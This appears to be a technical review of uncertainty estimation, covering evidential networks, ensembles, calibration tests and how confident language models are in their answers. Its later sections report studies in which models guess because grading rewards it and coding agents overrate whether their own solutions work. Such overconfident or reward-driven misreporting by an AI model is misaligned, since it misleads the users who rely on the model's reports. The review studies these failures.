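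The regulariser, an extra term that penalises evidence, prevents the collapse, so its weight $\lambda$ controls the spread. Jürgens and colleagues call this an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples. For a common group of losses based on logarithms, Shen and colleagues derive the exact result of perfect training on unlimited data:

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{\eta_k}{\lambda}$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the true probability of class $k$, so the total evidence is $1/\lambda$ for every input. Suppose a photograph has true class probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If the developer sets $\lambda = 0.1$, the parameters are 9, 3 and 1, and the uncertainty is 3/13, or 0.23. If the developer sets $\lambda = 0.01$, the parameters for the same photograph are 81, 21 and 1, and the uncertainty is 0.03.

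Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to shrink as a model is trained on more data, but the formula contains no term for the amount of data. Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on increasingly large samples. Accuracy rose, but the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

The original method of Sensoy and colleagues differs from the formula in that its penalty exempts evidence for the correct class. For photographs whose class is never in doubt, the loss does not limit this evidence, so the amount of it is not a meaningful count either.

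Jürgens and colleagues also compared the reported spread with a standard from statistics, which is how much an ordinary network's prediction varies when one draws a new training set and trains again. They used artificial data so they could draw as many training sets as they needed. For each training set size, from 100 to 1,000 examples, they drew 100 training sets and trained an ordinary network on each. The evidential networks' 95% intervals differed substantially from the range of these predictions, especially where there were no training data. Changing $\lambda$ did not bring the two much closer. They describe their standard as a pragmatic choice, not as the one true measure of epistemic uncertainty.

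Shen and colleagues found errors in two of the 2022 proofs. One of the results fails after correction, but their own derivation supports the main conclusion for every positive $\lambda$. In 2023, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued more generally that virtually no scoring rule based on outcomes can reward an honest second-order distribution. In the X-ray example, this is because each scan has only one label, so the labels depend only on the average chance. Shen and colleagues reply that the 2023 result does not rule out training a network to match a known second-order distribution, such as one from an ensemble.

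### Replies to the criticism

One defence of evidential learning is that many uses require only a ranking. To detect unfamiliar images, a system only has to give them higher uncertainty than familiar ones, by any margin. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains why evidential networks do well on such tasks. Shen and colleagues also consider them efficient detectors of unfamiliar images. In their tests with CIFAR-10, lower values of $\lambda$ always improved detection. The lowest value, 0.0001, detected best, but it sets a target of 10,000 units of evidence for every familiar photograph, which is far from a believable count. The defence therefore supports using the evidence to rank images, but not to decide whether an answer has enough evidence behind it.

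Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, defend the method by reinterpreting its uncertainty in Bayesian terms. The network starts from a prior Dirichlet distribution, and each label adds $\tau = 1/\lambda$ units of evidence instead of one, where $\lambda$ is the regulariser's weight. Choosing $\lambda$ therefore means explicitly choosing how much one label should count. Training then looks for the best approximation to the updated distribution. The spread represents "distributional" uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the class probabilities given one fixed network. Liu and colleagues reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about the network's weights, and they accept that the evidential measure does not fall to zero even with unlimited data.

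This account is coherent, but accepting it means accepting the critics' main point. Liu and colleagues support it by showing that their measure closely follows two standard measures of distributional uncertainty. Much of that agreement is automatic, because all three depend mainly on the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. An ensemble's epistemic uncertainty followed a different trend as the researchers corrupted the test images.

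Their own version of the method changes the strength of the prior and $\tau$ during training. It scored 92.6 out of 100 at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, on a measure based on precision and recall, compared with 85.0 for an earlier variant called R-EDL. At separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, it scored 85.4 and R-EDL scored 87.7. Its scores varied much more between runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 6 points, so the comparison does not establish which method is better.

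*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) replaces probability with possibility theory. Possibilities don't have to add up to 1, but the highest must equal 1. When there is no evidence about a photograph, "the chance of fox is above 0.5" and "the chance of fox is below 0.5" both have a possibility of 1. A uniform Beta distribution would give each a probability of one half, which Ni and colleagues consider too definite a claim when nothing is known.

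One method rates a prediction's plausibility by how well the best-fitting network that makes that prediction fits the data, and trains a network to approximate these ratings. The training target therefore comes from the data, but the final loss still includes a penalty whose weight the developer has to set.

To address this problem, Shen and colleagues return to using multiple networks. They train these on random subsets of the data, then train a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. As the data grow, the networks' predictions become more similar and the spread shrinks. The method was among the best in their tests at detecting unfamiliar images and finding wrong answers. It requires extra computation during training, and the result can only be as good as the spread it reproduces.

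### What the spread of an ensemble leaves out

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, a paper they revised in 2026, argue that ensembles and Bayesian networks also capture only part of epistemic uncertainty. Let $p$ be the true chance of an outcome, and let $\hat{p}$ be the estimate from a network with randomly drawn training data and random starting weights. The expected squared error has two parts:

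$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat{p}-p)^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat{p}]-p\bigr)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(\hat{p})}_{\text{variance}}$$

The spread of an ensemble's estimates can reflect only the part of their error that comes from variance, not the part that comes from bias. Suppose the true chance is 0.9 and three networks estimate it at 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62. Their average squared error is 0.0903, of which variance accounts for only 0.0003.

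Bias can arise because no network of the chosen design can represent the truth. Large networks can represent almost anything, so Jiménez and colleagues consider another source of bias more important for them, which is the regularisation that developers use to reduce overfitting to limited training data. It shifts every network's predictions in the same direction. The predictions alone cannot reveal this bias, because calculating it requires the true chance.

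Bias can also inflate the aleatoric estimate. A network that predicts a quantity such as temperature can also predict how noisy that quantity is, and it learns the noise level from the errors in its predictions. If the predictions are systematically off, these errors are larger and the estimated noise is too high.

Even the variance is incomplete. Networks differ because of random choices in training, such as the starting weights, and because another sample of training data would have led to different networks. If $D$ is the training data and $\gamma$ stands for the random choices, then

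$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\text{Var}_\gamma(\hat{p})\bigr] + \text{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat{p}]\bigr)$$

A deep ensemble trains every network on the same data, so its spread reflects only the first term. Training each network on a different resample of the data captures some of the second term, but the estimates were still too low in the researchers' experiments.

Their main example uses artificial data, with inputs $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs

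$$y = \sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \text{noise}$$

The noise has a standard deviation of $x^2$. Below $x = 0.4$, the curve goes through more than seven full waves with very little noise. Above 0.4, the curve is simple and the noise is much stronger. A good method should therefore report mostly epistemic uncertainty below 0.4 and mostly aleatoric uncertainty above it.

On the left, a deep ensemble failed to learn the true curve, but its epistemic uncertainty there was low and its estimate of the noise was far too high. The spread of the original ten-network ensemble reflected only the variation from random choices in training, so Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 new datasets and trained ten networks on each to measure the full variance. The example is artificial and deliberately difficult in one region, but they found similar problems with other methods and on a real dataset.

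They advise users to treat reported epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound and to check for bias separately, for example on held-out data. Treating it as a lower bound makes sense for ensembles but not for evidential networks. By Shen and colleagues' formula, an evidential network would still report epistemic uncertainty even if unlimited data left nothing more to learn about the class probabilities.

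### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau proposes a test that requires only one label per input. A two-class model is epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same second-order distribution $\Psi$, the outcome occurs as often as the mean of $\Psi$ predicts:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \Psi) = \bar{\phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is a probability drawn from $\Psi$, and $\bar{\phi}$ is its mean. Ordinary calibration groups inputs by the mean alone, so opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose a model gives each of 200 scans a mean probability of 0.7 that the patient needs a cast, with narrow distributions for 100 of them and wide ones for the other 100. If 80 patients in the narrow group and 60 in the wide group need a cast, the model is calibrated but not epistemically calibrated.

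Hoarau also states the condition in terms of the spread. If $r$ is how often the outcome occurs among these inputs, the model passes when

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r-\phi)^2\bigr] = \text{Var}(\phi)$$

and its epistemic calibration error is the average absolute difference between the two sides. Hoarau describes this as checking whether the reported uncertainty matches the real dispersion around the truth. But the left side always equals $(r-\bar{\phi})^2 + \text{Var}(\phi)$, so the variance cancels and the error is only the squared gap between the outcome rate and the mean.

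For example, the three networks above, which gave 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, pass if the outcome occurs 70% of the time, because both sides then equal 0.08. If all three had given 0.7, both sides would be zero and they would also pass. A calibrated model that never reports any spread therefore has an epistemic calibration error of zero.

In practice, few inputs receive exactly the same distribution, so Hoarau uses a clustering algorithm to group inputs for which the networks gave similar predictions, and compares the two sides of the equation within each group. Grouping can create an error where there is none. Suppose two networks give 0.9 and 0.5 for one scan, and 0.5 and 0.9 for another, and the true chance is 0.7 for both. The variance is 0.04 for each scan. If both scans end up in one group, each network's average is 0.7, so the difference between the networks disappears and the measured error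 is 0.04.

The benchmark turned CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a truck. The error was at most 0.01 for dropout, deep ensembles and a Bayesian neural network, and about 0.04 for random forests, which average many decision trees. Bayesian logistic regression had an error close to zero on nine tasks and 0.24 on the truck task. On MNIST, most of the methods had almost no error.

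Hoarau interprets the results as real differences in epistemic calibration, but the random forests' result may come partly from the grouping. Their ordinary ECE was at most 0.04, and a gap of 0.04 contributes only 0.0016 when squared. Larger gaps that cancel out in ECE could also explain the result.

Hoarau also proves that, in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread doesn't help predict the outcome once the mean is known. If the mean is 0.7, the outcome has a 0.7 chance whether the distribution is narrow or wide. If answers with wide distributions are wrong more often than answers with narrow ones and the same mean, the model is not epistemically calibrated, and a developer can use the spread to correct the mean. After that correction, someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs only the mean. The spread could still help them decide whether to gather more data or ask a specialist,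 provided it accurately measures how much of the uncertainty they could remove by doing so.

### How far the two arguments agree

Hoarau considers this theorem complementary to the argument of Jiménez and colleagues. Both imply that the spread does not reveal bias. Jiménez and colleagues compare each prediction with the true chance for that input, which they can know only for artificial data. Hoarau compares it with the average outcome among inputs with the same prediction, which anyone can estimate from ordinary labels. A model can therefore pass Hoarau's test and still have a large bias on every input, as long as the errors cancel among inputs with the same prediction.

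In the extreme case of the clear-cut X-rays, the true chance is always 0 or 1. If every network in an ensemble gives each scan a probability of 0.5, the ensemble has no spread and is epistemically calibrated, but every estimate is off by 0.5. The table applies the three kinds of calibration to this ensemble and to other combinations of predictions and scans.

| Predicted distribution | Actual scans | Ordinary calibration | Epistemic calibration | Higher-order calibration |
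|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on 0.5 | Ambiguous | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| All weight on 0.5 | Clear-cut | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Half on 0, half on 1 | Ambiguous | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Half on 0, half on 1 | Clear-cut | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Only higher-order calibration detects the two wrong distributions, and testing for it takes at least two independent labels per scan.

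## How language models' confidence is obtained and how accurate it is

A language model writes free text, so researchers have to decide what counts as one answer and how to measure the model's confidence in it. They can calculate confidence from the probabilities of the words, prompt the model to state it, compare repeated answers, or examine the model's internal activations. These measures often disagree, and changing the prompt can change which one looks better. The stated confidence of some recent models is fairly accurate on short questions, but overconfidence is still common, especially on hard questions and long tasks.

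### Why free text makes confidence harder to define

The probability of an answer is split among its possible wordings, so a low probability for one wording can mean that the model's confidence in the answer is low, or only that the answer can be phrased in many ways.

A long answer also contains many claims. If a biography makes 20 claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A confidence of 95% would suit a typical claim but be far too high for the whole text. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test in which models that reasoned for longer wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to make errors. Researchers therefore mostly test confidence on questions with short answers.

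### Reading the confidence or asking for it

Token confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Their product penalises length, since ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of only 0.35. Many researchers use the geometric mean instead:

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

For the ten tokens, this gives 0.9. But the geometric mean treats all tokens as equally important. If nine tokens of a sentence have a probability of 1 and the token that names the city has a probability of 0.3, the result is 0.89. The geometric mean is also not the probability of any particular event, so there is no reason to expect it to match accuracy without a correction.

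Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. It works with any chatbot, including those whose developers don't reveal token probabilities, and requires only a few extra words. However, the model generates this number as text, so it may not match the probabilities the model used to generate the answer.

A third method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and measures the probability the model assigns to the word "True". Because the question is about one proposed answer, the probability isn't split between different wordings. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was fairly well calibrated for large models on many single questions, as *Not One Belief* (2026) recounts.

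### Agreement among samples and semantic entropy

A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The share of samples that give the most common answer can serve as a confidence score. This requires deciding which samples agree, and semantic entropy does so by grouping them by meaning, usually with the help of another model. If $s_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

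$$H = -\sum_k s_k \ln s_k$$

Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital ten times.

| Answer | Samples | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 4 | Canberra |
| "It is Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "Canberra, in the ACT" | 1 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | Melbourne |

The entropy is 1.47 when each wording is counted separately. Grouping the samples by meaning gives shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.80. If all ten samples had named Canberra in different words, the semantic entropy would be zero.

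Another version weights the samples by their token probabilities instead of counting them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, compared the two on multi-step research tasks. Counting predicted failure better in all six comparisons, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.84, against 0.54 to 0.75 for weighting.

The counts can also define a second-order distribution. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a Beta distribution whose parameters are the number of samples in the largest group and the number outside it, here Beta(7, 3). A track record of right and wrong answers would give a similar distribution, but nobody has checked these ten answers. A model that said "Sydney" ten times would get a distribution with almost all its weight near 1, even if that answer was wrong.

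Sampling multiplies the computation required by the number of samples. It can also miss changes over longer periods, since ten samples taken within a minute would not reveal a change from one day to the next. The fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks, and *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases.

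### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small model that predicts whether an answer is right from the language model's internal activations, much as ConfidNet does for a classifier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, average the last layer's activations over the input tokens and feed the result, $\bar{z}$, to a network with two layers:

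$$c = W_2\,\phi(W_1\bar{z} + b_1) + b_2$$

Training adjusts the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the constants $b_1$ and $b_2$, while $\phi$ is a fixed function such as ReLU. The language model doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues first group the training answers by token confidence and use each group's accuracy as the target, so if 70% of the answers in a group are right, every answer in it has a target of 0.7. A probe needs access to the activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

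Internal measures of a model's confidence can give different values for the same text. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applied three of them to the written reasoning of QwQ-32B, an open model. The model's accuracy was 0.87 on competition mathematics and 0.11 on a set of very hard expert questions. On the harder set, a measure based on token probabilities fell from 0.80 to 0.61, one that also used activations fell from 0.89 to 0.82, and agreement among resampled steps fell from 0.79 to 0.70. All three measure certainty about individual steps, which helps explain why they stayed far above accuracy on the hard questions. The wording of the reasoning also became less decisive, but this change was much smaller than the fall in accuracy.

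### How the prompt changes the comparison

Published studies disagree about whether token confidence or stated confidence is better. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested whether the disagreement could come from how researchers measure token confidence. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, for a total of 20 settings.

Each model gave its best guess and a probability that the guess was right. Kim and Kang then measured the answer's token confidence with different text before it, but kept the same answer, stated confidence and mark as right or wrong. In the bare version, only the question and the word "Answer:" came before the answer. In another version, the answer came after the original prompt for a guess and a probability and the word "Guess:".

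| Signal, average over 20 settings | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had a higher AUROC than token confidence after the bare prompt, but a lower AUROC than token confidence after the original prompt. In all 20 settings, token confidence ranked the answers better after the original prompt than after the bare one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the change of prompt must have changed which answers had higher confidence than others.

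The average ECE of token confidence hardly changed because large increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. The gap between the two signals' ECE averaged 0.304 in absolute value with the bare question, and switching to the original prompt changed the gap by 0.287 on average. The signal with the lower ECE changed in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only changes where the statistical intervals supported the result under both prompts.

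Token confidence averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. If a model is right 60% of the time, the first average is 0.45 too low and the second is 0.13 too high. If it is right 30% of the time, the first is 0.15 too low and the second is 0.43 too high. Which prompt gives better calibration therefore depends on how hard the questions are.

Most of the change came from the instructions. Adding a request for a short guess, with no mention of confidence, changed the AUROC result from a 0.153 lead for stated confidence to a 0.019 lead for token confidence. A researcher who reports only that the prompt did not ask for confidence therefore omits a detail that can change which measure does better. The grading rule also had an effect, but its size depended on the prompt. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer changed the ECE gap by 0.181 when the model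 saw only the question, and by 0.005 with the original prompt.

Anyone claiming that one signal is better therefore needs to specify the prompt, the questions, the grading rule and the metric. Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt is a neutral baseline. If a system will use token confidence to decide whether to give an answer, they recommend reading it in the prompt that produces that answer. The effect also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they did not test closed models, long answers or models that reason before answering.

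Stated confidence had weaknesses of its own when Kim and Kang supplied the answers. Confidence was 0.114 higher when a right answer was written in the dataset's main form than when it was written in another accepted form. A right answer received only 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 22% of pairs it received less.

### ConfidenceBench

Companies often keep the token probabilities of their strongest models private, so tests of these models mostly use stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The table shows results for five of the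 models and for a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.344 |

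Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports a confidence of 0.25 has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than this, but the baseline is harder to beat than it sounds. The guesser scores well because three in four of their answers are wrong on average, and a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.25 has a penalty of only 0.0625. A model that is right half the time and always reports a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25, which is worse than the guesser's score even though the model is right twice as often.

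A fairer baseline gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's own accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, better than the 0.220 this baseline would score, so its confidence carried some information. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, far worse than its baseline of 0.247.

The researchers also conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The Brier scores barely support this, since the difference between Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 disappears in rounding and scores varied by 0.006 to 0.012 between runs. The difference in ECE is also small compared with the variation between runs. The skill score, which measures each model against a constant confidence equal to its accuracy, separates the two more clearly, at 0.44 for Claude and 0.28 for Gemini. Gemini matched Claude's Brier score largely by getting more answers right.

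More reasoning does not reliably improve calibration. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. An earlier test, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), found an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at very high effort and 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, although the two models had similar accuracy.

### Hard and easy questions

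Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones, a pattern psychologists had already found in people.

Difficulty is hard to measure on ordinary questions, so the researchers built the LifeEval question set. A typical question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model predicts the age at death and states the chance that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual chance for each prediction, so the researchers could compare the model's stated confidence with that chance instead of with a single outcome.

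When the prediction had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual chance of being right was 9.6%. As the range widened, making the task easier, the models tended towards underconfidence. One explanation is that confidence responds too little to difficulty. If a model's accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.3 but its confidence falls only from 0.8 to 0.6, it will be underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones.

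The researchers measured how much each model's overconfidence rises as the best achievable chance of success falls. A model that makes good predictions but never adjusts its confidence should have a slope of 1. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, and DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053. The five models sold as reasoning models had an average slope of 0.168 and an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, while the other six averaged 0.732 and 0.150. All 11 models are now old, and they may have had an advantage on this task because life expectancy is a familiar subject with published statistics.

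### Results for newer models

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy for models that answer questions by searching for evidence. In the version without buried evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers at least 90% confidence, with an average of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more. Its 97 most confident answers averaged 94.5% confidence and were 94.8% accurate, but a group of 20 answers averaging 86.2% confidence was only 65% accurate. The expected calibration error (ECE) calculated from these groups is about 0.05 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

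Language models' confidence was a poor guide to their correctness when they judged which answer a seventeen-year-old had written. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tended to be slightly more confident when it was wrong.

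Open problems in mathematics are a much harder test. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. For the other 87, the model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%, and its ECE was 0.513.

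Its ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.714, although nine successes are too few to measure this precisely. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would therefore have done better by starting with the high-rated problems. Some of the model's overconfidence may come from how it chose the list. If its estimates erred in both directions, a list of only the promising problems would contain many of the overestimates.

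The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports on RadLE 2.0, a radiology test with 200 cases and a confidence scale from 0 to 4. A confident right answer gains full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" counts as zero. Claude Fable 5 had the best score among 16 models, 758 out of 2,000, while radiologists scored 988.7. If the lower confidence levels work in the same way, the score is not proper, because a model would do best by choosing the highest level whenever it was more likely right than wrong. Mean trust also rewards exaggeration.

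Results for Gemini 4 and GPT-6 come from a test of when models decline to answer, which is a different signal from stated confidence. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54 out of 100. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 5% of all questions. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but scored 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. On an earlier version of the test, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43.

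### Agents in long tasks

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, for example by searching the web or running programs. If its confidence is low during the task, a user could stop it before it wastes more time.

Li and colleagues asked agents for a confidence score at every step of difficult research questions, using five open models and three sets of questions. Confidence at the final step predicted whether the answer was right with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

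One reason is that agents often abandon one line of search and try another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, 87% of attempts included at least one switch, and the average number of switches was 8.5. Confidence before a switch is about an approach that the agent later gives up. The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 before the last switch and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. Li and colleagues found that using the final confidence to decide whether to start again worked better than intervening during an attempt.

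Coding agents were much worse at judging finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks, then had another copy of the same model review each finished solution and estimate the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC after the work | AUROC before the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
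| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Estimates made before work began were slightly better at separating successes from failures, although the differences could be due to chance. A plausible-looking solution may distract the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. During the work, confidence fell in most attempts, but by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones.

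Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, this instruction lowered confidence in good and bad solutions almost equally. Platt scaling, a standard correction, lowered the ECE more than the instruction did, bringing GPT's original estimates to 0.01. It could not improve their AUROC because it leaves the order of the estimates unchanged.

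Differences between the tasks may explain why the final AUROC was high for research agents while results for coding agents were near chance. A research agent often finds a page that confirms its answer, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could read the code but not run it. The two studies also differed in their models and in how they asked for confidence, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

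### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In a 2025 OpenAI paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests encourage models to guess. If a right answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above 0. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* gives an example from the paper. On a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini appeared slightly more accurate than a small GPT-5 model, but it guessed far more often and was wrong 75% of the time.

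Training that rewards only right answers has the same effect, and it gives a model no reason to state its confidence honestly, because the confidence doesn't affect the reward. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* describes OpenAI's proposal to penalise wrong answers but not "I don't know". If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, answering has a positive expected score when

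$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k = 1$, as in AA-Omniscience, a model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With $k = 3$, it should answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.75. This scoring rewards a sensible decision about whether to answer, but not an accurate confidence estimate.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025 to reward the number as well by adding a Brier term. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

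$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

For an answer with a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The expected score is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is correct, and its value there is $p^2$. The model therefore scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability. If $p = 0.8$, stating 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.64, while stating 1 gives 0.60. An answer with $p = 0.6$ scores at most 0.36 on average.

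Some proper scores work less well when added to a reward for right answers. With the log score, an answer with an even chance of being right and a confidence of 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer the model knows to be false, given with a confidence of 0, has a reward of 0, so the model is better rewarded for giving the false answer. The Brier term avoids this because its penalty is never large enough to outweigh the reward from a better chance of being right.

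*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) used proper scoring rules to train agents in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. The agent attempted each task several times and stated its confidence at every step. Training then scored each stated confidence by whether the attempt eventually succeeded. ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the success rate did not drop.

The trained agent's confidence at its first step predicted which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much less able to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. It would therefore help a user decide which tasks to give the agent, but would be less useful for deciding when to stop an attempt that has gone wrong.

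A model's confidence can be accurate on separate questions but inconsistent across related ones. If a model gives a 0.6 chance that a painter was born in Paris, it should give at least 0.6 that she was born in France. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, models gave lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time, and common calibration methods did not fix this. Training that penalised a model when a set of bets could exploit its inconsistencies improved consistency more than training with the Brier score did.

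### Confidence over several turns

A model may change its answer when a user challenges it. Zhang and colleagues asked three open models questions and then replied with persuasive messages urging them to reconsider. The table gives the ECE for one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, on trivia questions.

| Signal | First answer | After the persuasive message |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.064 | 0.264 |
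| Agreement among samples | 0.198 | 0.281 |
| P(True) | 0.229 | 0.325 |
| Stated confidence | 0.220 | 0.417 |
| Trained probe | 0.050 | 0.023 |

Every signal except the probe became less accurate. Token confidence was the most accurate untrained signal on the first answer, but it lost most of its advantage after one message. Changes in confidence could also mislead. Across three sets of questions, in 23.7% of the conversations where Llama's token confidence rose, the model had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

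The probe did well partly because Zhang and colleagues trained it on marked answers from each turn of such conversations. The table does not show how well the probe would work under a different kind of pressure. On the same questions, the ECE of token confidence rose much less for Gemma 2 9B (from 0.102 to 0.155) than for Llama.

*Not One Belief* found that different confidence signals respond to different events in a conversation. P(True) ranked answers well at both turns. It changed mainly when the user contradicted the model, and barely moved when the user repeated the question or agreed. Stated confidence changed mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it followed the number of turns instead of the evidence, so a rise in stated confidence after a user agrees may not be a response to the agreement.

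### Hedged phrases as Beta distributions

Models often express confidence in words such as "probably", which different readers may take to mean different probabilities. Yeh and colleagues propose representing readers' interpretations of a sentence as a Beta distribution. Its mean is the typical interpretation, and its concentration, the sum of its two parameters, measures how closely readers agree.

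Suppose three readers interpret a sentence as expressing confidence of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Fitting a beta distribution to the mean and variance of these values gives a concentration of 6.9, or roughly Beta(4.8, 2.1). If the readers had said 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, the mean would still be 0.7 but the concentration would be 125. A narrow distribution here shows that readers agree about the wording, not that the evidence for the answer is strong.

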